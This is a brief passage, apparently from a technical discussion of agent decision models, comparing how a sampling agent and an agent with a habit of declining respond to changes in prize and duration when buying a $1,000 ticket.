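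Changing the prize separates the sampling agent from the agent with a habit of declining, whereas changing the time barely does. At the medium duration, the agent with the habit would buy the $1,000 ticket more than 99% of the time, while the sampling agent would still buy it 9.6% of the time.
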